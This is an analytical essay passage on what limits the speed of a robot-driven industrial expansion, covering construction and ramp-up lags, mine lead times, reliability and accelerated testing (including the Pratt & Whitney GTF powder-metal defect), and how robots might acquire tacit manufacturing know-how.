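The relevant lag is shorter than the construction time because builders don't use all the materials on the first day. If a factory takes two years to build and materials go in at an even rate, the average unit waits one year. The exact growth rate for even spending over T years is ln(1 + g₀T)/T. For two years this gives 0.48, close to the 0.49 for a one-year lag, so half the construction time is a good approximation of the lag. The effective lag would be longer if a company paid for expensive machines early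 and shorter if it installed them at the end.

A factory that takes a year to rise steadily from zero to its rated output loses half a year's production, as if it had opened at full output six months later. In an economy that doubled every year, half of the factories would still be ramping up, and industry would produce only 72 percent of its rated output. The 2017 tables behind Binder's estimates mostly describe plants that had finished ramping up, so they don't capture this loss.

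A factory that takes nine months to build and six to ramp up has an effective lag of seven and a half months, which gives a doubling time of 1.2 years. If construction took two years and ramp-up took 30 months, as in the median casting plant, the lag would be 27 months and the doubling time 1.9 years.

Plants that never reach their design output are a different problem, because they lower g₀. If every new plant settled at 72 percent of design output instead of the expected 90, g₀ would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. With a one-year lag, the doubling time would then rise from 1.4 years to about 1.65.

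By the same mathematics, a five-month doubling time would be possible even if factories took a year to build, but equipment would have to produce its own value every 2.8 months, compared with 7.2 months if there were no wait. The Forethought note is therefore mistaken in one of its reasons for rejecting that rate, that companies would have to build factories in weeks, about 50 times faster than now. Davidson and Hadshar are still right to treat the five-month figure as unrealistic, because very little industrial equipment can produce its own value in 2.8 months.

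### The lags in Binder's model

Binder uses the same halving rule, so the six-month lag he assumes for structures corresponds to a construction time of about a year. That is close to the usual time in China and half the usual time in the West. He thinks round-the-clock crews could finish structures in three to six months, which would make his assumption cautious.

Construction makes up about half of the capital in his fastest-growing economy, and his lag for equipment is one month, so the average lag is roughly three and a half months. With that average, the simple formula lowers his no-lag rate of 0.70 to 0.59, the same as his full calculation.

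His equipment lag covers transport, installation and commissioning, but he includes no separate term for a long ramp-up. A one-year ramp-up would add about six months to the average lag, lower the headline growth rate from 0.59 to 0.48 and lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 to 1.4 years. If structures also took two years to build, as is ordinary in Western construction, the rate would be 0.44, about a quarter below the headline rate, and the doubling time would be 1.6 years.

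Lags have a greater effect on the first doubling. In Binder's model of the changeover from today's economy, energy output doubles in 2.4 years under emergency utilization if new capital comes into use at once. With a half-year lag it takes 4.1 years, and with a one-year lag 5.6. A one-year lag adds more than three years because each round of expansion depends on the one before. New power stations need turbines and transformers, whose makers may first need new factories, and those factories need machine tools. The model also starts with no projects under way, so with a one-year lag nothing new opens in the first year.

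After adding realistic saving rates, Binder concludes that energy output would first double in roughly four to five years. If people reinvested only 30 percent of output and the lag were one year, the first doubling would take 6.7 years. If they reinvested half and the lag were six months, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second 2.3.

In his results, the time to the first doubling rises almost linearly with the lag. If that trend continued, a two-year lag would put the first doubling eight or nine years after full automation. Binder expects lags to be longest at first, while builders are still learning to use automated methods. But the economy may already have shifted toward making machinery before full automation arrives, which would shorten the changeover.

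### Mines

Mines take longer to open than almost any factory. A commenter under the Forethought note objected that a new mine needs over a decade to go from exploration to a feasibility study, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction and setting up production. Unlike a robot factory, it also has to be where the minerals are. The commenter assumed only that these steps are much slower than the growth Davidson and Hadshar describe, not that ore would run short or innovation would fail.

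Davidson replied that robots could still double every year if mines took three years to build, as long as builders opened eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. This would take a larger share of robot labor, but he thought the economy could spare it because mines cost much less than the rest of industry's physical capital. He also asked how much of the delay was due to bureaucracy, and how much faster the work would go if people or robots worked day and night and spent ten times as much.

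The commenter's argument is correct for construction. If mines take three years to build and the economy doubles every year, companies would have to start building mines today for an economy eight times as large. If they spread their spending evenly over the three years, the forgone growth would make mining capital about three times as expensive. In Binder's model, doubling the capital that mining, oil and gas need lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70 per year. Extending that effect proportionally to a tripling gives a rate of about 0.63, or a doubling time of 1.1 years instead of 0.88. He also asked who would finance mines if AI pushed up interest rates. The calculation already includes this problem, because higher interest rates reflect the same forgone growth.

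Binder makes a similar argument about chip plants. When readers suggested that the long lead times of these plants would slow the whole expansion, he answered that chips are a small part of the necessary capital and that companies could compensate by building more plants at once.

The objection about exploration is harder to answer in this way. *Let's get critical*, a newsletter article, puts the average time from discovery to first production at about 18 years, up from about 12 in the 2000s. New deposits tend to lie deeper, permits take longer, and small mining companies struggle to raise money for drilling, while construction is rarely the cause of the delay. An automated economy would have more capital and more drilling rigs, and governments could speed up permits. But if the economy doubled every year, a ten-year search for new deposits would have to begin when industry was about a thousandth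 of the size it would reach by the end of the search.

Known copper deposits could supply the first years of growth. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, nearly all of which is still in use, and geologists have identified about 2.1 billion tonnes more. Without recycling or new techniques, the identified copper could expand the stock of copper goods to about 3.6 times its present size, or nearly two doublings. In Binder's model, two doublings of energy output take six to seven years. If a mine takes three years to build, explorers would have only three or four years to find and prove the next deposits, which now takes over a decade.

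The deadline is less strict than this suggests, because aluminum can replace copper in most electrical uses. Aluminum wires need about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but they weigh half as much, and most overhead power lines already use them. Known reserves of aluminum ore are large enough for the first few doublings, even if the search for new deposits is slow.

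## How long physical testing takes

New plants start up badly mainly when their designs are new, because nobody has found the faults yet, and the same is true of machines. The objection is that a new robot, motor or furnace has to run in the real world before anyone can rely on it, and that some failures appear only after months or years, which faster thinking does not shorten. If so, proving a new machine could take years however quickly AI designed it. For example, an AI system might redesign a gearbox in an afternoon, but a steel shaft may need ten million turns before it cracks from fatigue, the damage that repeated loading does to metal. The objection has much less force for exact copies of old machines.

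### From prototype to approved design

Engineers usually design a machine, build a few prototypes and run them until something breaks. They then find the cause, change the design and test again. Once failures are rare enough, they stop changing the design and put it through qualification, a final test against a set requirement.

NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, an engineering handbook, describes a 1,500-hour test of a prototype of a complex machine. The prototype failed ten times, and a review board traced every failure to its cause and changed the design or the parts. The first three failures came within 43 hours, and only two came in the last 700.

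Reliability improves more slowly as testing goes on. In a common model, the mean time between failures (MTBF) rises in proportion to the test hours raised to some power. NIST suggests 0.3 as a cautious value for planning and 0.5 as an optimistic one. Raising the MTBF tenfold takes 100 times as many test hours with an exponent of 0.5, and over 2,000 times as many with 0.3. More prototypes would supply those hours sooner, but the team would still have to wait for failures, make new parts and check that the changes worked.

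### How many hours a test needs

Qualification often means showing that the mean time between failures (MTBF) is above some minimum. If robots fail at a constant rate, the chance that they run for a total of T hours without any failure is e^(−T/M), where M is the MTBF. For an MTBF of 20,000 hours, this chance falls to 10 percent when T reaches 2.3 times 20,000, or about 46,000 hours. Engineers who see no failures in 46,000 hours can therefore say with 90 percent confidence that the MTBF is at least 20,000 hours.

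A hundred robots would need 19 days to accumulate the running time that would take one robot more than five years. A thousand would need less than two days.

Good machines often fail such a short test. A robot whose true MTBF is 40,000 hours, twice the requirement, would have a 68 percent chance of at least one failure in 46,000 hours. Allowing a few failures makes good machines more likely to pass but lengthens the test. The table uses NIST's factors for 90 percent confidence.

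| Failures allowed | Total hours needed | Time with 100 robots | Chance that robots twice as good as required pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46,000 | 19 days | 32% |
| 1 | 78,000 | 32 days | 42% |
| 4 | 160,000 | 67 days | 63% |
| 10 | 308,000 | 128 days | 84% |

American military programs sometimes use a "three times rule," described by STAT T&E COE (2013), a center that advises them on testing. Testers run a system for three times its required mean time between failures (MTBF), and if it fails no more than once, they have 80 percent confidence that it meets the requirement. For a 20,000-hour requirement, 100 robots running around the clock would finish the test in 25 days. Testing for random breakdowns is therefore a small obstacle for anyone who can build a few hundred test machines.

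### Why more robots do not reveal slow wear

Testing 100 robots for 460 hours each can replace testing one robot for 46,000 hours only if old robots are no more likely to fail than new ones. Reliability Analytics' *MTBF Test Time Calculation* states this condition as a constant failure rate with no wear-out. Fatigue, corrosion and creep (the slow stretching of a part under steady load, especially when hot) violate it because they depend on each machine's age or use.

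Suppose that 63 percent of gearboxes wear out within 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of nonstop work, and that the chance of failing by an earlier age rises with roughly the fourth power of that age. The average gearbox then lasts about 9,000 hours. But only one in 220,000 fails within the 460 hours of the 19-day test, so a hundred of them would almost certainly pass and appear to have an MTBF of at least 20,000 hours.

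Testing more robots at once helps a little. The first failure would typically come after about four months with 100 gearboxes on test, and after about six weeks with 10,000. Testing a hundred times as many machines thus shortens the wait only about threefold, whereas it would shorten it a hundredfold if the failure rate were constant. If a fault cannot start until a coating has worn through, testing more new machines will not reveal it before then.

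### Tests that speed up wear

Engineers can also speed up aging with accelerated life testing. They run parts faster, hotter or under heavier load than in normal use, and calculate from the results how long the parts would last in service. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite, whose builders may have eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years.

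The simplest way to shorten a test is to use the product more often. A washing-machine bearing that typically lasts 12 years at 8 loads a week lasts about 10 months at 112 loads a week. Engineers can learn something useful within weeks, since they don't need every bearing to fail. This works because a washing machine is idle most of the time. Robots in an industrial explosion would already work day and night, so testers would have to make them move faster or carry more, which changes the forces on their parts.

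Heat speeds up many chemical processes, including some kinds of corrosion and the aging of plastics and glues. The usual formula for how much faster a part ages is

acceleration factor = exp[11,605 × E × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvins. E is the activation energy in electronvolts, which measures how strongly the process responds to heat. If E is 0.7, 1,000 hours at 80°C age a part as much as 19,000 hours at 40°C, but if E is 0.5, they age it only as much as about 8,200 hours. An engineer who assumes E is 0.7 when it is 0.5 could therefore overestimate the part's life more than twofold. Two kinds of damage in the same part may also have different values of E.

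Testing under heavier loads raises a similar difficulty. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of metal springs that stopped after 5 million compressions. The engineers wanted to know how many compressions it would take to break a tenth of the springs under a lighter load. One assumption about how life depends on load gave 900 million, and another gave 84 million. The data fit the first assumption better but could not rule out the second, so the engineers had to rely on experience with similar materials.

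Too much stress can also cause failures that would never happen in normal use. In a test of light-emitting diodes at six temperatures and two levels of current, a new kind of failure appeared in the hottest, highest-current group. When engineers included those results, they got physically impossible estimates of how long the diodes would last in normal use. In another case, a company spent heavily to remove a fault that only the test conditions could produce. Missing a real failure is more dangerous. A test that greatly speeds up one kind of damage may barely affect another, which then appears for the first time in service.

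Escobar and Meeker quote a warning that acceleration factors of 10 "are not unreasonable" but that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination." Computer chips are an exception. NIST reports factors of several hundred to several thousand, known from earlier tests, for the gradual movement of metal atoms in a chip's wiring. A factor of 10 is a safer guess for a mechanical part. Checking a ten-year life would then take a year, during which an economy that doubled annually would double once.

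### Hidden defects in a fast-growing fleet

Fast growth makes late failures more dangerous because most machines are young. If the stock doubles every year, 75 percent of all machines are less than two years old. A faulty part that goes into every new machine and first breaks after two years would therefore be in 75 percent of the stock by the first failure. If engineers then needed six months to find the cause and correct production, the share would rise to 82 percent.

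The table gives the share of machines with the defect when the first failures appear, assuming that machines otherwise last ten years.

| Time until the defect shows | Doubling every year | Doubling every three years | Growth of 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 23% | 11% |
| 2 years | 75% | 41% | 22% |
| 5 years | 97% | 76% | 54% |

The damage depends on how owners respond to the defect. If they had to scrap every affected machine at once, a defect that stayed hidden for two years would leave them with a quarter of their machines, and industry would return to its size of two years earlier. At worst, then, a defect would delay growth by about as long as it stayed hidden, plus the time needed to correct production. If this happened once a decade, industry would lose two of every ten doublings, and its average growth rate would fall by a fifth.

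The loss would be smaller if owners could let the machines run until they failed, because even machines that last only two years can make enough copies to keep the stock growing fast. A defect that made machines fail before they could make that many copies would also show up sooner.

### Contaminated metal in jet engines

Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan (GTF) jet engine shows how long a manufacturing defect can stay hidden. The company makes the engine's heavy, fast-spinning disks from metal powder, and one of its own plants produced powder with microscopic contamination, according to the aviation news site AirInsight. AirInsight's *RTX expects GTF groundings to peak this quarter* dates the affected parts from late 2015 to the third quarter of 2021. Aviation Week's *What's The Status Of Pratt & Whitney's PW1000G Program?* says they went into critical positions in "basically every" GTF made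 over five or six years.

In March 2020, the contamination caused a failure in an older Pratt & Whitney engine, the V2500. On December 24, 2022, a compressor rotor in a GTF broke apart as an Airbus A320neo accelerated for take-off, and the crew stopped the plane. AirInsight's *Material anomaly requires more Geared Turbofan inspections* reports that Pratt & Whitney then reviewed its production records and method of analysis, and found other disks that could fail much earlier than it had thought. Its parent company, RTX, disclosed the GTF problem in July 2023, almost eight years after production of the affected parts began.

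That September, RTX (2023) said 600 to 700 more engines than planned would need to come off their aircraft by the end of 2026. It planned inspections every 2,800 to 3,800 flights and a life limit of 5,000 to 7,000 flights for the disks. A jet that makes five flights a day takes about a year and a half to reach 2,800. The FAA's order, *Airworthiness Directives; International Aero Engines, LLC Engines* (2024), required ultrasonic inspections and early replacement of several kinds of disk and rotor.

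The repairs took much longer than the inspections. RTX expected each engine to be away for 250 to 300 days, according to Aviation News Online's *RTX counts the cost of PW GTF manufacturing issue*. Groundings of GTF-powered aircraft peaked at 648 in March 2025, or 28 percent of the fleet, according to IATA's *Urgent action needed to ease engine MRO bottlenecks*, though that count includes aircraft waiting for other engine repairs and parts. The Air Current (2026) found hundreds still waiting for powder-metal inspections three months into 2026, while Pratt & Whitney had to divide its output between spares for airlines and new engines for Airbus. Groundings fell by 25 percent in the first half of 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Airlines get grounded jets flying again, but engine bills linger* (2026).

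In an economy that doubled every year, 98 percent of machines would be less than six years old. A shortage of spare parts would also be harder to fix, because the plants that make the parts might have the same defect as the machines that need them.

However, a robot economy might not need to react so strongly. Regulators and airlines took engines out of service because a disk that bursts in flight can kill passengers. AirInsight knew of no earlier failure like the one in December 2022. The owner of an unstaffed factory could keep running suspect machines and replace the few that broke. That would be reasonable for a robot arm, but not for a large turbine or a chemical reactor, whose failure can wreck the plant around it.

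### What simulation has replaced so far

Proponents reply that AI could find most faults in simulation, before anyone builds a prototype. Engineers already do some of this with digital twins, computer models that they update with measurements from a real machine. The survey *Digital Twin AI* (2026) reports that these models shorten aircraft design by letting engineers study airflow and structural strength before physical tests. *Space AI* (2025) reports that simulation is becoming the main way to compare spacecraft designs before building hardware, but engineers calibrate those models with test results and any available flight measurements. For a new material, they have to collect those data first.

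AI can also speed up planning for physical tests. *Automated Hardware Validation Test Plan Generation for Large Scale AI Datacenter Platforms* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that write test plans for data-center hardware, but the tests themselves are still run on actual equipment. The paper notes that digital twins are often of limited use for this work because making them more accurate makes them more complex.

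Physical trials remain important for robots and vehicles:

- *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, a newsletter article, observes that simulators tend to get contact between objects and the behavior of soft materials wrong. Developers therefore have to check every new version on real robots.
- *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins for Testing Automated Driving Controllers* (2025) connects a physical car, one-tenth of full size, to a simulated road. It expects digital twins to give results comparable to hardware tests, but treats tests with a physical vehicle in the loop as a step before road tests.
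- *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins* (2026) recommends testing and adjusting AI models on the physical machine, because models trained in simulation often do worse in the real world.

Factory trials of humanoids also take years. In 2026, the robot maker Boston Dynamics was starting tests with Hyundai and expected more advanced pilots in 2027 and factory use around 2028, according to McKinsey's *From demos to deployment*. Part of that time is for customers to get used to robots, a step an automated factory would not need.

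Simulation probably saves the most time by reducing the number of prototypes. Suppose a new robot needs three rounds of prototypes, and each round takes two months to build and four months to test. Development then takes 18 months plus design time. AI that designed instantly would remove only the design time, but if simulation caught enough faults that one round was enough, building and testing would take six months. The final endurance test would still be needed, and simulation is least reliable for endurance if the wear process is new.

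### Building before the tests are finished

Copying proven designs avoids most long tests and most slow start-ups. The mills, furnaces and power stations behind Binder's headline growth rates already have long service records, so the main untested machines are the robots and equipment modified to run without people. Copied designs still need quality checks, since the GTF's fault was in the metal.

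Owners can also keep building while a test runs. Waiting for a two-year endurance test before starting mass production sets industry back two years, whether or not the machine has a defect. If the owner builds at once and a serious defect appears after two years, scrapping the machines puts industry roughly where waiting would have left it, and if there is no defect, industry is two years ahead. An owner in a fast-growing economy would therefore often do better to take the risk, provided that the machines work well until they fail and don't damage anything else. The choice is less clear if an older, proven design is almost as good.

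A large fleet also produces data quickly. A million robots running nonstop log 24 million hours a day, so even a random fault that occurs once in a million hours would appear about 24 times a day. But these data are little help in predicting faults in robots older than any in the fleet. Owners could get earlier warning of wear by running a few hundred pilot robots, built with the same parts from the same suppliers, two years before mass production.

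Owners could limit the damage further by using several designs. If four independent designs each had a quarter of production, a defect that appeared in one of them after two years would be in about 19 percent of machines instead of 75 percent. But each design would need its own tests and spare parts, and different designs can still share a fault, as when contaminated powder got into both the V2500 and GTF engines.

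## Learning manufacturing know-how that is not written down

Copying a proven factory avoids most long tests, but the copy works well only if whoever runs it knows what the original staff knew. Much of that knowledge isn't in any manual. Skeptics argue that AI would need years or even decades to acquire it, even with very good robots.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s and later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell." People recognize a friend's face, for example, without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi described a Hungarian factory that imported a machine for blowing light bulbs and failed for a year to make one flawless bulb with it, while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

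The sociologist Harry Collins has studied such failures for decades. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into formulas, diagrams or instructions. He says it can stay unwritten because experts keep their tricks secret or don't realize what a newcomer needs to hear. They may be able to show something but not describe it, or do something important without noticing. People can also do some things, such as speak grammatically, without knowing how.

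For factories, it is more useful to sort tacit knowledge by how a robot could get it:

- Unrecorded know-how is anything that people could write down but haven't, because it seemed obvious, because they wanted to keep it secret, or because they never noticed that it mattered.
- Bodily skill is the ability to do something by feel, such as tightening a bolt without stripping its thread. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, call it somatic tacit knowledge.
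- Local knowledge consists of facts about one machine or site, such as a pump that takes longer to warm up than its twin.

Once one robot has a physical skill or some unwritten know-how, its owner can copy it to every similar robot. But each new plant needs knowledge specific to it.

### The vanished chip workers

In his debate with Ajeya Cotra, Timothy Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as the settings that keep one machine from causing a particular fault. Lee expects similar gaps in written knowledge throughout the economy, though he allows that people might by then have automated much of the routine work and given AI the information it needs.

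The thought experiment makes the task harder than a real changeover to robots would, for two reasons. First, the workers vanish overnight. That suits a debate about whether AI could survive without humans, but in an industrial explosion people would still be alive, and companies could question them, film them and employ them alongside robots for years. Second, only textbooks remain. A real chip plant would also have computers storing its recipes (the settings for each step), maintenance records and years of sensor data. These would include many of the settings Lee has in mind, though often not the reasons for them.

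Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on the work, because automating it is profitable. If they haven't, Cotra argues, AI may be capable enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee doubts that automating a chip plant would be so profitable. It would save salaries, but the plant might not run any faster, and he assumes that machines already do most of the routine tasks. Figures for TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, partly support his view. The company has about 83,000 employees. At an illustrative $100,000 each, they would cost $8.3 billion a year, or about 7 percent of its 2025 revenue of roughly $122 billion.

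Cotra and Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, answer that the larger gain would come from opening more plants, since trained staff are scarce. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary, for example, made a profit of NT$36 billion, over $1 billion, in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Profit Soars 663% YoY in 1H26* (2026). At that rate, opening a similar plant a year early would be worth more than $2 billion, while a staff of 3,000 at $100,000 each would cost $300 million a year. Companies therefore have a strong reason to automate know-how wherever a shortage of it delays expansion.

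The incentive is weaker for small suppliers. A company that makes one specialized valve gains little from recording everything its ten employees do, and Collier raises the same worry about the many components further up the supply chain. Cotra answers that developers will train general-purpose robots on a very broad range of physical tasks, much as they trained language models on many kinds of writing. That would help robots learn physical skills, but somebody would still have to buy or rediscover the valve maker's trade secrets.

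### Attempts to copy from documents

Collins's best-known case is the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory announced it in 1970, and other laboratories tried to build their own. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) describes interviews at seven British and five North American laboratories. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on someone from there.

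Often the experts did not know what mattered either. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser and gave up when they could not get it to work. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that a builder with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode would be too long, and its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, would stop the laser from working. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

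Builders also did not know what they could safely ignore. One British laboratory could not machine its electrodes as precisely as the equations seemed to require. Another succeeded by filing its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory succeeded with lengths of aluminum banister rail.

These failures support Lee's point about textbooks, but personal contact solved most of the problems with fairly little effort. Anyone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

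The sapphire case took much longer. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long sapphire crystals keep vibrating once set in motion, and for about 20 years no Western laboratory could match their results. In 1998 a group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. They succeeded in June 1999, during his second visit. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for only part of the 20 years, since Western scientists also had few ties to Moscow and some distrusted the results. Once the groups began to cooperate, they needed about a year, including about three weeks of working side by side.

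Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because the people copying them usually could not visit the original builders. In 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, write that Soviet physicists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Part of that time went into producing plutonium in a country ruined by war. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. American weapons designers told Mackenzie and Spinardi that even computer programs of up to a million lines did not remove the need for human judgment.

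An American experiment in the 1960s provides counterevidence. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how a weapons laboratory recruited young physicists who knew nothing about bombs and gave them only unclassified information. They produced a credible design in about three years. However, they never had to manufacture the bomb, which is the stage where unwritten skill matters most.

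The US government lost the know-how to make Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76 nuclear warhead, after production stopped around 1989. When the National Nuclear Security Administration decided in 2000 to make more, it had few records of the process, and almost all the experienced staff had left. *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2009 report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that the agency had allowed two years to relearn the process but lost half of that time because its new facility opened a year late. The agency also practiced less at an existing pilot plant than it had planned. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the agency spent $69 million on the production problems.

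The new Fogbank was at first too pure. Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records and only later found that an impurity in the old material was essential, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. They had to change the process to add the impurity back. NNSA has since said, in answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that the new material is at least as good as the original.

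Interviews with the original workers might not have prevented this if none of them knew that the impurity mattered. Sensor logs would have helped only if someone had measured the impurity. But Fogbank is weak evidence for a delay of decades. Relearning took eight years at most, and some of that time was due to a delayed building, interrupted funding and a dispute over safety rules.

### How long relearning by experiment takes

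In each of these cases people had to relearn how to make one product, whereas an advanced chip goes through about a thousand steps, and several of them could be wrong at once. Suppose 20 settings each have two plausible values. If engineers can measure each setting's effect separately, 20 tests are enough to find the right values. If they can only learn from a finished chip whether all 20 are right, they might have to search through about a million combinations.

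An advanced chip takes roughly three months to pass through a plant. AI could try many combinations at once and choose them better than people do, but 20 rounds of finished chips would still take five years if each round depended on the last. Engineers avoid most of this wait by running test wafers through a few steps at a time, which gives answers in days. Cotra's second reply is therefore stronger for mistakes that show up quickly than for those that appear only at the end of a long process. Lee's timescale of decades would require many slow experiments in sequence, with little help from the records in the plant's computers.

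### Learning without an apprenticeship

AI developers could collect much of this knowledge while people still do the work. They have several methods, and each misses something.

| Method | What it captures well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor logs | Settings, temperatures and results of every run | Anything without a sensor, and the reasons for adjustments |
| Video of workers | Order of actions, tools, posture | Force and touch |
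| Interviews | Reasons, tricks, memories of rare faults | Habits that workers have never noticed |
| Demonstrations by remote control | Movements the robot itself can make | Skills the operator cannot perform through the robot |
| Practice on real machines | What works, even if no expert knew it | Rare faults, and mistakes too costly to repeat |
| Simulation | Millions of cheap attempts | Physics that the simulator gets wrong |

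The methods work better together. A video of a working TEA laser would have shown where to put the capacitor, even if the builder had never thought to mention it. An interview could have revealed that rough electrodes were good enough.

Touch is the hardest to record. Collier summarizes Rodney Brooks as arguing that nobody has sensors that could collect the signals human dexterity depends on. She adds that others expect robots to make up for poor touch with different sensors, as self-driving cars supplement their cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

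Collins also doubts machines because, according to Taber's (2013) review of one of his later books, he thinks an important form of tacit knowledge belongs to a whole society and people draw on it in ways that machines cannot. In the sapphire paper, Collins had said that people can pass on abilities like speaking grammatically only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models have since learned to write grammatically from text. Learning an ability that nobody can explain therefore doesn't always require an apprenticeship, if there are enough examples.

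Text is much more plentiful than recordings of physical tasks such as aligning pumps, but robot developers are narrowing the gap. In November 2025, the American company Generalist said it had 270,000 hours of recorded physical work and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At 2,000 working hours a year, the 270,000 hours equal 135 years of one person's work.

### What robots have learned so far

More demonstrations make robots faster and more accurate, though the gains are slow. In June 2025, Figure reported on humanoids that turned parcels so a scanner could read the labels. Increasing the demonstrations used for training from 10 to 60 hours cut the time per parcel from 6.8 to 4.3 seconds and raised the success rate from 88.2 to 94.4 percent. Six times as much data roughly halved the failures. If that pattern continued, a success rate of 99.9 percent would take about a million hours of demonstrations.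 That is a long extrapolation from two points, but a thousand robots working nonstop would log a million hours in six weeks.

Robots that practice on the real task can learn from far less data. In a 2025 paper in *Science Robotics*, Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, described robots that learned jobs such as inserting computer memory and fitting a timing belt. After one to two and a half hours of practice per task, with a person stepping in to correct mistakes, the robots succeeded on almost every attempt.

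Some robots have also worked for many hours at a time. In April 2025, the startup Dyna Robotics reported that its robot had folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, at about 60 percent of human speed. Its success rate was 99.4 percent, or about five failures over the day. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence had a robot make espresso drinks for 13 hours. The robot's software had been trained on human corrections and the robot's own attempts. On the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

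The best recent factory result came in 2026, when AGIBOT's humanoid ran for 140 hours with a 99.9 percent success rate. In late 2025, AGIBOT said that robots on a pilot electronics line could learn a new skill in tens of minutes by practicing there. If such results hold for many kinds of work, physical skill could become the easiest kind of tacit knowledge to acquire.

Most of these tasks are short, and the robot can tell within seconds whether it has succeeded. Mistakes do more harm in maintenance. Suppose a repair takes 50 actions, and one unnoticed mistake ruins it. A robot that gets each action right 99 percent of the time would complete only 61 percent of repairs, while one that gets each right 99.9 percent of the time would complete 95 percent. Maintenance also requires finding the causes of rare faults, which is a different skill from moving well. A robot can't practice on a fault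 that occurs once a year, though its software could learn from every plant where that fault has occurred.

### Copying a skill to every robot

Each human apprentice starts almost from the beginning, and an expert's skill is lost when they retire or die. A robot's owner can copy what the robot has learned to a million identical robots within hours. If AI needed three years to learn how to make ball bearings, that delay would occur only once, because later bearing factories could open with robots that already had the skill.

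Copying know-how has limits. A robot with a different hand may need to practice again, and a company that spent heavily on its know-how may refuse to share it. New products also need new know-how, so the delay would recur with each major redesign.

Learning local knowledge lowers the growth rate because it takes time at every plant, even an exact copy. Suppose equipment takes a year to enter service, which gives a doubling time of 1.4 years in the earlier calculation. If every plant then lost the equivalent of three months' full output while learning the quirks of its site, the doubling time would rise to about 1.5 years. Before rounding, the difference is six weeks per doubling, so local learning would take about 26 doublings to delay growth by as much as the three-year wait.

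### Standard factories

The chipmaker Intel developed a method, called "Copy Exactly," for copying plants without knowing which details matter. When Intel moves a process from a development plant to a production plant, engineers copy everything that might affect the result, including the layout of pipes, unless that is impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming benefit. Staff from the new plant train at the original one. In earlier transfers, the new plant often started with a lower yield, the share of chips that work. Intel reported that with Copy Exactly, new plants matched the original almost from the start.

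The method can preserve know-how that nobody has identified. If NNSA had been able to rebuild the old Fogbank process in every detail, the impurity would have been present even though nobody knew why. But a plant designed to run without people cannot be an exact copy of one that employs them. Engineers would have to find out which of the workers' habits mattered, at least for the first unstaffed plant of each type.

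TSMC's American plants show how much a careful transfer of know-how can achieve and how much must still be learned on site. The company decided in 1996 to build its first, WaferTech in Washington State, and the project went badly. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, report that operations took four years to become normal and that profit margins on identical products stayed 20 to 25 percent below those in Taiwan.

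TSMC's Arizona plant also started slowly. The company could not find enough skilled people to install its equipment and pushed its target for full production from 2024 to 2025, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024). Yet by October 2024, the plant's early yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues note that this comparison overstates Arizona's performance, because the process was already mature and the early Arizona chips were small, which makes each one less likely to contain a defect.

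The second Arizona plant may start up faster than the first. At the first, TSMC held a ceremony for the arrival of equipment in December 2022 and began volume production about two years later. Equipment for the second is due in the last quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). TSMC plans to begin volume production there in the second half of 2027, which would be roughly 7 to 15 months after the equipment arrives. These dates are still plans. The second plant will also use a more advanced process, though TSMC has already run it for years in Taiwan.

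The company relied on people to carry its know-how across the Pacific. Three of the five main construction contractors came from Taiwan, and Patel and colleagues point out that only so many Taiwanese engineers are available to start a plant abroad. If AI had the same knowledge, the supply of experts would no longer limit how many plants could open at once.

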